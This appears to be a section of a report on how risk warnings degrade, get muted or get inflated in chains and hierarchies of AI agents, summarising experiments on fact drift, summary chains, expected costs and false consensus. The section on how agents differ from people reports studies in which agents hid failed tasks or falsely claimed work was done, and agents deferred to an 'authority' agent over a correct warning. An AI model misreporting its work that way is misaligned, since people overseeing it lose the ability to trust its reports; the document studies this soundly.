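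Facts also disappear when agents have to change the style of a text. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 BuzzFeed news articles in different styles, such as for teenagers or in a humorous tone. GPT-3.5 also answered ten factual questions that GPT-4 had written about each article. It answered about 96% correctly at first, but under 60% after the eighth rewrite. Some of the wrong answers may have come from GPT-3.5 misinterpreting a joke that still contained the fact. GPT-3.5 is also an old model, and the study does not show how a current one would do.

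Huang and colleagues tested a chain of three agents. An engineer agent interpreted a technical report on a product, a designer agent wrote an advertisement from that interpretation, and a product manager agent polished the advertisement. Only the engineer agent saw the report. GPT-5 compared the final advertisement with the report and scored the drift from 1 (fully accurate) to 10 (fabricated). The average score was 6.4 over five products with three runs each. A score of 4 to 6 meant that the advertisement left out important constraints, and 7 or 8 meant that it had severe inaccuracies.

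Of the 61 changes the researchers classified, 32 were omissions, 24 were exaggerations, and five were misrepresentations or fabrications. An advertisement is supposed to make a product sound good, so these exaggerations would presumably have weakened any warning in the report. Agents writing for a safety committee might exaggerate the hazards instead. The experiment had no comparison in which one agent wrote the advertisement directly from the report, so the drift may have come from the task more than from the number of agents.

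Researchers could measure alarm by fixing the size of a risk and seeing how an agent responds. *RelLedger* (2026) contains prompts of this kind, which tell an agent that an event has a 35% probability of having occurred, then ask how willing it would be to warn someone else, what probability it would pass on, and whether it would describe the report as unconfirmed. Researchers could put the same questions to every agent in a hierarchy to see at which level a warning became stronger or weaker.

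### Summaries of summaries

Some hazards become clear only when someone puts several observations together. One inconclusive test means little, but five inconclusive tests from five teams might reveal a fault. If each supervisor leaves out the inconclusive results, nobody further up can find the pattern.

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) studied a similar problem using 56 small text games whose rules the agents had to discover. In one game, the agent had to set two dials correctly and press the right buttons in time, or everything stopped. In chains of eight agents, each agent played once and left a note of up to 300 characters for the next. Liu compared these chains with a single agent that played eight times and remembered everything.

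All six models learned less in the chains than when a single agent made repeated attempts. For four of them, the eighth agent in a chain did about as well as a single agent on its fourth attempt, and for the other two it did worse. The table shows average scores, from 0 to 5, for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol in the second half of each sequence, on the ten games where it lost the most.

| What the player had to go on | Score |
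|---|---|
| A 300-character note based on the previous note and one game | 1.65 |
| A 300-character note based on the full record of all earlier games | 3.47 |
| The full record itself | 4.29 |
| Its own memory of all earlier games | 4.24 |

The length limit therefore explains less of the loss than writing each note from the previous one does. Writing the note from the full record recovered 70% of the loss for this model and 82% for GPT-6 Astra, but only 40% for a weaker model. Asking GPT-6.1 Sol to list what it had confirmed, ruled out and left open made no real difference at the same length, but a note of 1,500 characters helped a lot.

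The hidden rules included 64 about dangers, and players did not treat these differently from other rules in their notes. This does not support the idea that agents favour threats, although a player trying to win has good reason to write down every kind of rule. When a note contained a false statement, GPT-6.1 Sol repeated it in the next note 60% of the time and corrected it 16% of the time. So early errors often survived even with a capable model, although each new player could check the note against its own game.

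An agent that leaves out its doubts can also keep the next agent from checking its work. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has to compare dates connected with two founders. It may be unsure which founder the question means, yet produce a fluent answer that shows no sign of this. The agent that verifies the answer then has no particular reason to look closely. However, *LProp* (2026) points out that detailed descriptions of uncertainty make the input longer and take more computation to process, while compact ones lose the detail.

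### What muted and inflated warnings cost

Suppose delaying the database update costs $10,000 and removes the risk of losing the data, which would cost $1 million. At a 2% risk, going ahead has an expected cost of $20,000, so the company should delay. But if the warning reaches the person as 0.2%, the expected cost appears to be only $2,000, and the person will probably approve the update.

Inflation can also lead to the wrong decision. If losing the data would cost $200,000, the expected cost at a 2% risk is $4,000, so a $10,000 delay isn't worth it. But a person who reads that data loss is "likely" will delay anyway. On average, the first mistake costs the company $10,000 and the second costs $6,000.

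People are more likely to notice a needless delay than a muted warning. Each needless delay costs $10,000, and somebody will complain. An update that goes ahead after a muted warning turns out fine 98 times out of 100, much as most shuttle flights returned safely. A company that adjusts its agents in response to complaints could therefore make their warnings too mild.

The choice of model can also change how many alarms a person receives. *Dual-Stage LLM Framework for Scenario-Centric Semantic Interpretation in Driving Assistance* (2026) had several language models interpret identical driving scenes with people nearby. The models differed in their average risk ratings and in how often they rated a scene as high-risk. A model could rate the scenes as fairly risky on average and still rarely raise an alarm. Fewer alarms mean fewer needless interruptions but can delay a driver's response to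 a borderline danger.

Inflated warnings become more harmful when there are many of them. Suppose a person receives 1,000 warnings a month, of which 20 are about real problems, and has time to investigate 50. If the agents have marked all of them as urgent, the person must choose more or less at random and will find one real problem on average. If the agents had instead kept their original estimates, which gave 100 of the warnings a 15% chance of being right and the rest about 0.6%, the person could check 50 of those 100 and find seven or eight real problems on average.

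After months of false alarms, the person might also stop reading the warnings. None of these studies of agents tested that, and a supervising agent may not react as a person would. An agent that starts each task afresh has no memory of earlier false alarms, but it would still have trouble choosing among 1,000 urgent warnings if it were told to pass on only the most serious.

### How agents differ from people in a chain

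AI agents sometimes hide failures, even though they have no job to lose and so should have less reason than an engineer to keep bad news from a superior. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested 11 widely used agents on tasks that they could not complete properly, for example because a file would not download. All 11 sometimes withheld the failure from the user or claimed to have done something they had not. Nobody had told them to deceive, and no attacker was involved. In the database example, a worker that could not run two of the tests might report that all three had passed. The head agent could then mislead the person even if it copied the report exactly.

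Agents can also defer to a superior. In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, five agents chose a medical treatment. One proposed a plan that followed the guidelines, and another recommended a wrong treatment. The final decision followed the second agent's advice in all ten runs when the researchers presented that agent as an authority, and in none when they did not. A supervising agent that wrongly plays down a hazard might therefore overrule a worker's correct warning because of its position.

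A clearer difference is that a supervising agent with permission can open the original test log in seconds, while most people in the diffusion chains had no access to the source. Liu recommends keeping the full record and giving it to whichever agent writes the next summary. This might restore lost facts but not the balance of the message, as seemed to happen when the original was reintroduced in the nuclear power chains. Researchers would need to repeat that experiment with language models to find out whether the same thing happens.

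People in a chain also differ from one another, while the agents in a hierarchy may all be copies of one model. Suppose three supervisors review a warning and each has a 20% chance of wrongly dismissing it. If their errors are independent, all three will dismiss it 0.8% of the time (0.2³ = 0.008). If they are identical and make the same mistake for the same reason, the figure could be as high as 20%. A person who sees three agents agree could not tell these two cases apart.

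*Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) calls this kind of agreement "false consensus" and attributes it to similar models, prompts or training biases. Hammond and colleagues suggest using different models to reduce the problem, but note that different models' training data overlap a lot, so supervisor models from three companies could still share a tendency to make warnings too calm or too alarming.
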